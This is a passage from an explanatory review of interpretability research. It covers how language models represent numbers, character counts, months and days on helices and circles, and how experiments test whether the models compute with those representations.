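Most of GPT-J's wrong answers were off by exactly 10, with 45.7% being 10 too low and 27.9% being 10 too high. Kantamneni and Tegmark checked whether the model was failing to carry. If it were, answers that were 10 too low should have been more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, and they were not. They instead suspect that the errors arise in the step that turns the helix into an answer. GPT-J's final scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the correct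 answer also score highly. A slight tilt towards smaller numbers would explain why its wrong answers are more often too low.

A model could in principle add using the line alone, by laying one length after another. The researchers fitted a line to GPT-J's number activations and found an almost perfect fit (R² = 0.997). Yet adding along this line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J got more than 80% right. Even a small error in position gives the wrong number. The small circles protect against this by placing neighbouring numbers far apart.

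### Four steps in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers, numbered from 0 to 27, and divided it into four steps:

1. The model represents a and b as helices, each at the position of its own token.
2. A small set of attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies both helices to the last position, where the answer is due.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18, with help from a few attention heads, produce a helix for a + b.
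4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 and a few more heads turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

In activation patching experiments, restoring the outputs of just 20 of GPT-J's 448 attention heads had 84% of the effect of restoring them all. Eleven of those 20 carry the two inputs, five write the answer late in the model, and four in layers 15 to 18 do some of both. The MLPs have more influence on the result, and 11 of the 28 account for 95% of their combined effect. When the researchers kept about 1% of the model's neurons and held the rest at their average values, it still answered 80% of the test prompts correctly.

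The boundary between the third and fourth steps is based on two measurements. From layer 14 to layer 18, helix(a+b) fit the MLPs' outputs increasingly well, and those outputs affected the answer mainly through later layers. From layer 19 on, the fit worsened, and more of each MLP's output went directly into the scores.

### Replacing activations with the formula

To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum, replaced the new number's activation with the helix formula's output for the original number, and measured how much the score of the original answer rose. They compared the helix with the real activation and with three other descriptions: the circles without the line, a polynomial with nine terms, and principal component analysis (PCA), which used no formula and kept the nine directions along which the activations varied most.

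They repeated the test on five other tasks. The table gives the largest rise that Kantamneni and Tegmark found at any layer.

| Task | Real activation | Helix | Circles only | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.83 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.52 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 4.25 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 4.85 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
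| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Find x if x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.34 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix had 86% of the effect of the real activation, while PCA had 73% with the same number of directions. So the helix captures what the model uses for addition better than PCA, which finds only the directions of largest variation. The polynomial is as flexible as the helix but had only 37% of the effect, so being a smooth, flexible curve is not enough. Most of the helix's advantage comes from the circles, since the line added only a little.

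PCA did better than the helix on three tasks: dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0. The last is the most surprising, because the answer is a itself and the model has nothing to calculate, yet the helix had only 68% of the real activation's effect. GPT-J's activations must therefore carry information about a number that the helix doesn't describe, and the model uses it even to repeat the number.

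Several checks make it unlikely that the result for addition is just an artifact of fitting a helix to the data. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, while one fitted to 80% of the numbers still worked on the other 20%. When the researchers deleted the helix's nine directions from the activations, performance on addition fell about as much as when they deleted the whole activation.

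The formula also works at the position where the model gives its answer. At some layers, helix(a+b), with its nine directions, was a better replacement for the activation there than PCA with 27. The researchers also fitted the input of each important neuron with a formula made up of linear terms and waves in a, b and a + b, with the same four periods. When they replaced the real inputs with these formulas and held all other neurons at their averages, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs.

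### The step nobody isolated

These experiments show that the helices for a and b reach the last position and that a helix for a + b appears there a few layers later, but not how the MLPs compute that helix from the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the angle-addition identities, as in the Clock algorithm, but they could not isolate that calculation.

This gap matters because small networks can use different algorithms, such as the Clock and the Pizza, to compute the same answers from the same circles, and the GPT-J results do not distinguish between them. The neuron formulas do not help either, since they include waves in a + b and so take part of the result as given. Kantamneni and Tegmark write that GPT-J uses the Clock algorithm, but their evidence covers only what goes into the addition and what comes out.

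The account is also weaker for Llama-3.1-8B, the best of the three models at addition. The helix described its input numbers well, but helix(a+b) had less effect at the last position than in GPT-J or Pythia. Llama's MLPs have a different design, which multiplies two sets of results together, and the researchers think Llama probably uses a modified method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) later located the combining step in Llama, where 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18 form groups that each compute the sum for one period. A competing account describes the neurons that do arithmetic as a "bag of heuristics" rather than parts of a single algorithm.

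### Circles across model families

Three models from 2021 to 2024 are a small sample. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. They found that the 63 strongest waves were the same in all eight models. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, so the exact figure means little. Embeddings of other tokens that the models share showed no such agreement.

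*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found strong waves at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system it examined, including models that are not transformers. It also showed that a strong wave does not guarantee that a simple probe can read the corresponding remainder.

Štefánik and colleagues also tested whether the circles appear when a model reads ordinary writing. Earlier studies had used bare sums and short templates, but theirs used quantities, measurements and times from texts about subjects such as medicine and cooking. They built probes based on the assumption that a model represents a number as a combination of sine waves, and tested them on numbers left out of the training data. Across six models, the probes usually identified the exact number more than 90% of the time, and were least accurate in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked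 on most other layers, so the code changes little as the activation passes through the model.

Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on natural text, while probes trained on natural text worked on both. This is a reason for caution about the helix, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted it only to arithmetic prompts. The overall form of the code may apply to other text even if the fitted table of weights does not.

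Models split longer numbers into several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues found that the activation at such a number's last token also contains the earlier parts of the number. From this activation, they could read the part just before the last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy fell to nearly zero for parts five tokens back.

Their probes show mainly that the information is present, but one experiment tested whether the models use it. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, the researchers shifted its activation towards the wave pattern for the right one. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and up to 42% in division, which shows that later layers respond to the pattern. The method is not a practical way to fix arithmetic, because the researchers had to know the right answer. The study covered only models with at most 30 billion weights.

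### Where the circles explain less

In a more recent model, visible circles were a poor guide to what the model uses. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) studied Gemma4-12B, which can add and subtract numbers given as text or as an image. The study used an optimization procedure to search for a small set of directions, rather than starting from a formula. The goal was that copying the activation along those directions from one problem to another would also transfer the answer. With 22 directions, this worked in 69% to 86% of cases, depending on the operation and the format.

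They then picked out the 11 directions closest to the Fourier features. In Llama-3.1-8B, these produced about 84% of the effect of the full set. In Gemma they produced 23% and the other 11 only 7%, so the full effect appeared only when both halves changed together. Gemma's activations form a clear circle with period 10, but when the researchers moved them along the Fourier features, the model gave the intended number about 5% of the time, no better than chance. The same intervention worked 52% of the time in Llama. The researchers call the circles in Gemma a signature of the number code rather than the basis on which it works.

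Gemma writes its answers digit by digit, while Llama writes any number up to 999 as a single token. Gemma therefore has to choose the first digit while keeping the rest of the answer available, a step that is absent when a helix is converted directly into a one-token answer. Juan and colleagues divided the 22 directions into 9 that affect the choice of the next digit and 13 that the output step does not use. When they changed only the 13, for example from the pattern for 52 to the pattern for 57, the model still wrote the 5. In 77.6% of trials, it then wrote the second digit of the substituted number.

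Numbers in text and numbers in images were also encoded in different places. Directions learned on text sums and reused on images of the same kind of sum, or learned on images and reused on text, had on average 53% of the effect of directions learned for the task itself. Rotating and rescaling them raised this to 91%. So the numbers keep the same arrangement in both cases, but in differently oriented parts of the residual stream. A helix formula with a single fixed table C would not capture this difference, but one with a separate table for each kind of input might.

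### Multiplication and longer sums

The angle-addition identities apply only to sums, so multiplication needs a further method. Circles appear there too. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL to multiply, they found waves with the familiar periods and one with a period of about 3.3. In Gemma, Juan and colleagues could read the product's rough size before its exact value, much as GPT-2-XL got close to a sum before reaching it. But the multiplication code was spread more widely and changed from layer to layer, so they left multiplication out of their main experiments.

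In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) studied the mistakes that five small models made on 16,991 multiplication problems. Qwen3.5-2B got 56% of the problems right. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. A model with separate codes for size, for odd and even, and for the exact digit could make such errors if only the exact-digit code failed. However, the odd-even effect was much weaker in two other Qwen models, at 68% and 70%, and absent in the Llama and Gemma models. Bolton and colleagues did not examine any activations, so the link to circles remains a hypothesis.

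Representing numbers well also does not give a model a general method of addition. A person who has learned column addition can add numbers of any length. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a model's accuracy collapsed on longer numbers even when a probe could read the remainders of the inputs and the sum more accurately from its activations. The paper notes that longer numbers are also harder to represent, so addition may not be the only source of the failure.

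### How strong is the mathematical description?

The helix fits activations well for numbers below 100, but it can replace only some parts of the model well. When GPT-J does addition, replacing the activation for an input number with the helix loses about 14% of the effect, and using the related formulas for neurons loses about a quarter of the performance. In the network that adds modulo 113, the formulas seemed to leave out little except noise, but what the helix leaves out of GPT-J's activations cannot be mostly noise, because the model uses some of it in other tasks. There is also no formula yet that can replace the MLPs in the step that combines two helices into one.

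None of these studies includes a proof. Running GPT-J on all 10,000 sums establishes that it gets 80.5% of them right, whereas an exact Clock algorithm would get every sum right. A proof based on the helix would also have to account for the other 1,950 sums, so it would need to describe the model's errors as well as the trigonometry.

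## What other computations have been described this way?

Researchers have found geometric descriptions of several computations besides arithmetic. The most detailed is from the commercial language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents how full a line of text is as a position on a curve in six dimensions. Others are from toy networks that combine permutations and small transformers trained on artificial sequences. Researchers worked out one of the descriptions on paper before comparing it with small trained networks.

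### Counting characters to break a line

Emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width. To predict such text, a language model has to predict the newline character that ends each line. A person can see when a line is full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, without the number of characters in each.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, solves this problem. In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so the model should start a new line, and it gives a newline a probability of 0.79. To predict line breaks correctly, the model needs the number of characters on the line so far, the line width, the difference between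 the two, and the length of the next word. It has to infer the width from earlier lines.

The researchers rewrapped ordinary prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

The model stores the character count along a twisting curve, although a linear probe can predict the count almost perfectly from the activations after layer 1 (R² = 0.985). When the layer 2 activations are averaged for each count from 1 to 150, six directions explain 95% of the variance among the averages. The curve lies mostly within these six dimensions and looks like a helix in the first three. Fourier features describe it well, explaining at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of directions.

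The bends keep neighbouring counts apart, as the helix does for numbers. On a straight line, the activations for high counts would have to be very large to keep them apart.

The model builds the curve in its first two layers. Each token's embedding already contains the token's length, and attention heads combine these lengths into a count. For the first few tokens of a line, a counting head attends almost entirely to the last newline and adds a fixed estimate to the residual stream. A head that does this for four tokens adds an estimate of about 16 characters, because tokens average about four characters each. Further along the line, the head spreads its attention over recent tokens, adds a larger estimate, and corrects it if those tokens are longer or shorter than average.

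The output of each first-layer head lies close to a straight line. The heads switch over at different distances from the newline, so their sum forms a curve. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The count is still approximate, with a typical error of about five characters in the researchers' probes.

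### Comparing two curves by rotation

The model stores the width of each completed line at the newline that ends it, on a second curve much like the first. Attention heads then compare the two curves. A head computes how much attention to give an earlier position by multiplying the current activation by one table of weights and the earlier activation by another, then taking the inner product of the two results. The inner product is large when the results point in similar directions.

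In what the researchers call boundary heads, these tables rotate the count curve so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when the current line is nearly full, whatever the width. If the curves were single circles on which each character turned the angle by w, the attention score for a count i and a width k would be

cos(w(i + ε − k))

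where ε is the offset produced by the rotation. The score is highest when exactly ε characters are left. The Clock algorithm scores its candidate answers with the same kind of formula. With the count and the width each on a straight line, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing with both instead of peaking at a particular difference.

The model uses sets of about three boundary heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, because a single head's output is similar when 5 characters remain and when 17 remain. The heads' combined outputs trace a curve in two dimensions, on which each number of remaining characters has a different position.

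Near the end of the model, the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word vary along nearly perpendicular directions, like the two axes of a graph. A straight line separates the points where the word fits from the points where it doesn't, so a single weighted sum is enough to decide whether the word fits. The researchers derived such a boundary from average activations and tested it on real text. Given one position with a line break and one without, it ranked the two correctly 91% of the time. The researchers note that this cannot be the whole mechanism, because it does not explain how the model handles words made of several tokens. They also did not establish how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines.

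### Interventions and a visual illusion

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by changing the activations. Deleting the six count directions greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. In a finer test, they subtracted the average activation for 42 characters from the aluminum example and added the average for another count. Making this change only in the six count directions, at the last two tokens and in three early layers, was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The two directions for characters remaining passed the same kind of test.

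The researchers also used the mechanism to predict a new error. They had noticed that in git diffs, which list changes to files, some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one attend to "@@" instead. There, "@@" can mark where to start counting. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum example, where it has no such meaning, the heads attended to it and the model stopped predicting the newline correctly. The researchers compare this to a visual illusion in which arrowheads at the ends of a line make it look longer or shorter.

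They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately, and the few that badly disrupted the prediction were mostly code symbols or delimiters. Strings that drew more attention away from the newline tended to disrupt the prediction more. This is good evidence for the mechanism, because a formula that only fitted the activations would give no reason to expect "@@" to matter.

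### Features or a curve?

The researchers were not looking for a curve when they found it. They first tried probes and patching but made little progress, partly because they did not know that the model kept the character count and the line width separate. They then used a dictionary of sparse features, which automatically breaks activations down into millions of directions, only a few of which are active at once.

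Ten of these features follow the character count. One is active between about 35 and 55 characters, and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count falls between them. The researchers could reconstruct the whole curve closely from these ten features alone, apart from slight kinks. Neuroscientists have found a similar arrangement in mice, whose "place cells" each respond to a particular location.

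The same representation can therefore be described as ten overlapping ranges or as one continuous curve. A boundary head can be described as a long list of which count features match which width features, or as a rotation. Gurnee and colleagues regard both descriptions as true but say that the list carries a "complexity tax", because it breaks one simple operation into many pieces. The mathematical description is shorter here, but a researcher can fit a curve only after working out which variable to plot, whereas software can find features automatically. The main variables also have ordinary names, such as "characters left on the line", although this doesn't show whether the model could report their values.

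### Does the curve appear in other models?

Outside researchers cannot examine the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so several groups have looked for the curve in models with public weights. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tests five model families on lines 150 characters wide. GPT-2 models predicted at most 19.7% of the newlines, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8% and Gemma-2-9B 77.9%. T-Tech suggests that training on formatted text matters more than model size.

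In the models that broke lines well, the average activations usually formed a smooth curve, with three directions explaining at least 94% of the variance. GPT-2's curve was much less clear. The count was easiest to read somewhat later than in Claude, most often between layers 3 and 6. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the curve made one turn about every 155 characters. Since all the lines were 150 characters wide, that period may come from the test text rather than the models. The study relied on probes and did not test whether the models use the curve.

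Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) ran that test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*. Deleting three directions at layer 5 made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random directions had little or no effect. They then trained the model to move its activations towards a perfect helix, without training it on line breaks. Its average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6.

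However, copying the improved helix into the original model reduced the error only to 12.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from other changes made during training. The helix affects the model's answers, but its imprecision is not the main cause of the model's mistakes.

The rotating comparison also appears in a different task. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026), in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to write sentences of a given length, such as ten words ending in "telescope". Three attention heads in layer 18 compare the current position with the target length, using two aligned curves like those in Claude. The model can also infer the target length. When a prompt contained two random strings of equal length, the model predicted that a third would be the same length. Patching in activations from the ends of shorter strings made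 it predict an earlier end to the third. The same heads were active near the ends of tweets, DNA sequences and haikus.

The pattern does not extend to every ordered quantity. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines two Gemma models and one Qwen model. The models represented column numbers in tables and the nesting depth of brackets mostly along one dimension, and indentation in code along two or three. They represented the size of numbers in ordinary text, measured in powers of ten, along four or five dimensions, with no clear order. When Bassi and Tomar replaced the main directions with those from another value, probes became much less accurate. They did not test whether the models' output also changed.

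### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of group composition. A group is a set of actions that can each be undone, where doing one action after another has the same result as a single action in the set. The turns of a clock hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to rearrange five cards. Unlike in addition, the order of two rearrangements can affect the result.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained small networks to work out the result of two such rearrangements. They proposed that the networks use a representation, which assigns each action a matrix, or square table of numbers, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining actions. The algorithm has three steps:

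1. Convert the inputs a and b into matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab), the matrix of the combined action.
3. Score each candidate c by multiplying ρ(ab) by the matrix that undoes c and adding up the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest when c is the right answer.

The Clock algorithm is a special case. For addition modulo p, each number's matrix is a rotation. Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)).

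For five cards, the main network used two representations. One is a single number, which is +1 if an even number of swaps produces the rearrangement and −1 if an odd number does. The other uses 4 × 4 matrices. For a candidate answer c, the trace in this second representation is the number of cards that c puts in the same place as the right answer, minus one. The right answer therefore scores 4, and an answer with two cards swapped scores 2.

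These two traces explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's scores, and replacing the full scores with them lowered the loss by 70%. When Chughtai and colleagues deleted the part of the neurons' output that corresponds to the 4 × 4 matrix ρ(ab), the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment and reached a different conclusion. They found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices, apart from the +1 and −1. In their account, the neurons sort rearrangements into sets called cosets, such as the set of all rearrangements that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

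One neuron can test for this set. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in place 5 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 1. The card that started in place 5 ends in place 1 only if k and m are equal. The neuron adds two numbers, one for k and one for m. As k goes from 1 to 5, its number is −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4. For m, the numbers are 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4. The sum is zero only when k equals m. ReLU also turns negative sums into zero, so a second neuron with the signs reversed has to detect those. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, identify every rearrangement.

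Stander and colleagues tested this on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to zero, but reversing both signs left it at 100%, as the account predicts. Replacing ReLU with absolute value, which lets one neuron detect both kinds of nonzero sum, reduced the average loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

The final scores could not settle the dispute, because the two accounts involve nearly the same number. The number of cards that two rearrangements put in the same place equals the number of cosets of this kind that they share, and it differs from the 4 × 4 trace only by one. Wu and colleagues partly reconciled the accounts by showing that the neurons fit both descriptions and have a more specific structure than either describes. The neurons' values come from a small set of vectors, and the matrices only rearrange the vectors within that set. For five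 cards these are five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and for four cards they can be the corners of a tetrahedron.

This structure also explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 representation more often than another of the same size. The more common one needs at least 25 neurons, one for each pair of its five vectors, while the other has ten vectors, so it needs at least 100.

Wu and colleagues based their accuracy proofs on this structure, and many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to follow their account. Proofs based on the coset account could not guarantee accuracy above zero for any network. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that could not be following the coset account, and the results went in the same direction. A description can therefore pass several intervention tests and still be incomplete,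 even for a toy network whose task mathematicians fully understand.

The choice of representations also varies between training runs, and *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists predicting it as an open problem. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) shows that simplified two-layer networks learn representations one at a time, starting with those most prominent in the input encoding.

### Beliefs as points in a triangle

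Another line of work starts from the mathematics of prediction. Imagine a machine with three hidden states that emits A, B or C at each step. An observer who sees only the letters can do no better than keep a probability for each state and update it by Bayes' rule. These three probabilities are called a belief state. If bᵢ is the probability of state i before the letter x appears, the new probability of state j is

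new bⱼ = Σᵢ bᵢ · P(x, j | i) / P(x)

Here P(x, j | i) is the chance that a machine in state i emits x and moves to state j, and P(x) is the overall chance of seeing x.

Suppose each state emits its own letter 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. After each letter, the machine stays in its state 80% of the time and moves to each of the others 10%. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees A should update to 0.66, 0.17 and 0.17. If B comes next, the probabilities become 0.311, 0.535 and 0.154. Because the three probabilities add up to 1, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle. Each letter moves the point, and for some machines the points for all possible sequences form a fractal.

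In 2024 Adam Shai and colleagues trained small transformers to predict the output of such machines, without giving them the hidden states. The researchers calculated the correct belief state for each sequence and fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the triangle. The mapped activations reproduced the predicted pattern, including the fractal. The activations also differed between belief states that give the same odds for the next letter but different odds for later ones, so the networks had learned more than they needed to predict the next letter. This evidence comes from fitting a map to the activations, not from changing them.

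The number of possible hidden states grows quickly when several machines run at once. Five independent three-state machines have 243 joint states, so a joint belief state takes 242 numbers to describe. Separate belief states take two numbers per machine, or ten in all. Bassi and Tomar cite a 2026 proof by Shai and colleagues that transformers learn the separate belief states, each in its own set of directions, perpendicular to the others.

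Applying this to large language models is harder because researchers don't know the hidden states behind ordinary text, which they would need to calculate the correct belief state. They can create a simpler case inside a prompt. *belief manifolds and how to steer along them 1* reproduces an experiment in which Llama 3.2 1B reads a list of integers drawn at random from a distribution and predicts the next one. When one parameter of the distribution changed and the other stayed fixed, the activations at layer 15 moved along a curve. This suggests that a trained language model represents its estimate of the distribution geometrically, but the match is much looser than it was for the fractals in the small networks.

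### Following many paths at once

Models such as Coconut feed activations back as input instead of writing out their reasoning. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Hanlin Zhu and colleagues, 2025) examines what such a "continuous thought" can do that a written step cannot. It uses a problem in which the model has to determine whether a network of one-way roads contains a route from a starting point to a destination.

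They designed a two-layer transformer on paper and proved that it solves the problem. Each place v has its own vector uᵥ of length one, perpendicular to all the others. After c steps, the continuous thought is the scaled sum of the vectors for every place reachable in at most c steps:

thought = (1/√N) × Σ uᵥ

where N is the number of places in the sum. At each step, attention finds all the roads that leave any of these places and adds the places they lead to.

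Suppose roads lead from A to B and C, from B to D, and from C to E. The thought starts as A, becomes (A + B + C)/√3 after one step, and becomes (A + B + C + D + E)/√5 after two. To check whether E is reachable, the model takes the inner product of the thought with E's vector. The result is 1/√5, or about 0.45, but it would be zero for an unreachable place. A model that writes out its steps has to name one place at a time, so it might go to B and then D before having to go back.

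On a map with n places, the number of continuous steps needed is at most the length of the longest of the shortest routes between connected places. A transformer of fixed depth that writes out its steps needs on the order of n² steps with the best known method, though a faster written method may exist.

Zhu and colleagues also trained small transformers on the problem and found that their continuous thoughts combined several possible paths, although the training did not require them to explore more than one. So training can produce the kind of search the construction describes, at least in small networks on this problem. It is unclear whether large models that reason in activations search in the same way, because ordinary problems rarely come with a map that researchers could use to check each step.

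## Does a circle inside a model show that the model computes with it?

Days of the week and months of the year repeat, so they are a natural place to look for circles in a language model. A model that has to name the month six months after August could start at August on a circle of months and turn six steps, as the Clock algorithm would. But it could also use the circle only to store the month in the question, and work out the answer in some other way. A plot of the activations for the twelve months would show the same circle in both cases, so the plot can't show whether the model computes with the circle.

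### Finding circles for days and months

In 2024 many interpretability researchers assumed that a model represents each concept along a single direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for exceptions: features with at least two dimensions that cannot be split into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude roughly fail this test, because each can vary without the other. A point on a circle passes, because its horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions.

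A dictionary of sparse features tends to cover a circle with many features that point in similar directions. The researchers therefore grouped similar features, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2-small they inspected about 500 of 1,000 groups and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B they inspected about 2,000 groups and found clear circles only for days and months. In the Mistral circles, "weekend" fell between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

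They then tested the models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 day prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 had both circles but completed only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can have a circle without a working calculation that uses it.

### Moving a day around the circle

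Engels and colleagues tested whether Mistral and Llama use their circles. They fitted a probe that reads a day's position on the circle from the activation at that day's token. They then changed that position to a different day's and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, so the circle was the only source of information about the day at that token.

In early layers, this changed the scores of the possible answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that other day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last position. In Mistral, the researchers also tried points inside and outside the circle and found that the answer depended mainly on the point's angle. They had found the dictionary's circle in layer 8 without searching specifically for days of the week, and it worked nearly as well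 there as the fitted probe. In layer 6, the dictionary's circle still worked, while the probe from layer 8 had almost no effect.

This is good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle. But a model that rotates the circle and a model that looks up each day's number from its angle would respond to these interventions the same way.

Engels and colleagues had only indirect evidence about the next step. They took Mistral's activations at the last position in layer 25 and subtracted everything they could predict from the starting day alone or the number of days alone. The answers formed a clear circle in the remainder. They suggested that the models may use something like the Clock or Pizza algorithm in their late MLPs, but they did not isolate such a calculation.

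### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues looked for that calculation in Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of the Llama model. To find the month six months after August, the model could add 8 and 6 as ordinary numbers and then convert 14 into February, instead of moving six steps around a circle of months. Both methods give the same answer, but their intermediate steps differ. The numbers 2 and 14 are the same point on the circle, so a model that moves around it never distinguishes them.

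The researchers first had to find where the model combines the month with the number. They used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which a researcher copies only the part of an activation that should hold one variable. For example, if they copy the month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", the model should answer December. They used an optimization procedure to choose the directions to copy, 8 for months and days and up to 16 for hours.

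Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting month, day or hour, or the number to be added, at the last position, and this worked 93% to 99% of the time. Immediately after that MLP, swapping the starting month mostly stopped working, and swapping the whole answer worked 85% to 98% of the time. The MLP in layer 18 therefore does a major part of combining the two inputs. Plain sums showed a similar change at the same place, although swapping a single input there worked only 62% to 64% of the time.

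If Llama rotated a circle of months in layer 18, that circle should be visible at the last position. Probes found a circle of starting months or days at the token for the month or day, but they could not reliably find a circle of answers at the last position until layers 22 to 25, after the model had already combined the inputs.

The strongest evidence comes from patching between plain sums and questions about months. When the researchers copied the answer directions from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, Llama answered February. Transfers into month questions worked about as often as Llama answers comparable questions correctly without patching, and transfers for days and hours worked at least 40% of the time.

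They then patched in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, and Llama answered 14. More than 60% of these transfers produced the expected number or that number plus 100, such as 114. The extra 100 may appear because sums of months never reach 100, so Llama doesn't need to specify the hundreds digit. None of the transfers produced a month. Questions with the same answer but different sums, such as 3 and 15 for March, also produced different numbers, which a circle of months cannot explain. Even when Llama named the wrong month, as it did for twenty months after October, the transfer produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

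Llama's ordinary mistakes also fit this account. With steps of up to 24 months, it answered every question correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of those with a higher sum. A method that adds first and converts afterwards needs an extra operation for the higher sums, whereas on a circle, going from December to January is like moving between any other two consecutive months.

### The circles that do the adding

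The sum itself still involves circles. Feucht and colleagues found Llama's 28 addition neurons by searching the layer 18 MLP for neurons whose output lies largely along the answer directions for plain addition. These 28 make up about 0.2% of the neurons in that MLP, and they include nearly all the neurons that met the same standard for days, months or hours. The table shows Llama's accuracy when the researchers set either the 28 neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero. For days, months and hours, the table covers steps of up to one full cycle.

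| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 neurons set to zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |
| Plain addition | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |

The neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and none has period 7, 12 or 24. Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of the activation. In 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading responds mainly to the starting hour and the other to the number of hours to add. In one neuron, for instance, the first reading is strong when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the number to add is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The angle-addition identities require multiplying a quantity from each input. Each neuron's output can be drawn as an arrow in the plane of its circle, and the arrows in a group add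 up to one that points roughly to the angle of the sum.

Two of the neurons distinguish odd numbers from even ones. When the researchers switched off only those two, probability moved from the right answer to the numbers just above and below it. This would be expected if the model used the Clock algorithm and lost the circle with period 2.

The researchers also trained probes for these circles on plain sums and used them to steer the model's answers to questions about months, days and hours. Four months after March is 3 + 4 = 7, or July. To change the answer to June, they set the angle on each circle to the angle for 6. Averaged over all the questions, probability moved to the intended answers, but they had to make the circles ten times their natural size, and the results for individual questions were uneven. Steering worked well for "seven months after January" and largely failed for "three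 months after January". They conclude that these features may not be enough to override what the later layers do.

The results for days of the week are less clear. Transfers from day questions to sums gave numbers four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5, but steering worked best with Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. Feucht and colleagues say they do not understand how Llama numbers the days, although the table leaves little doubt that it uses the same neurons. They also did not study how the model converts 14 into February, so the circle of months could still play a part in that step. They tested only one model, so their results do not show whether Mistral works the same way.

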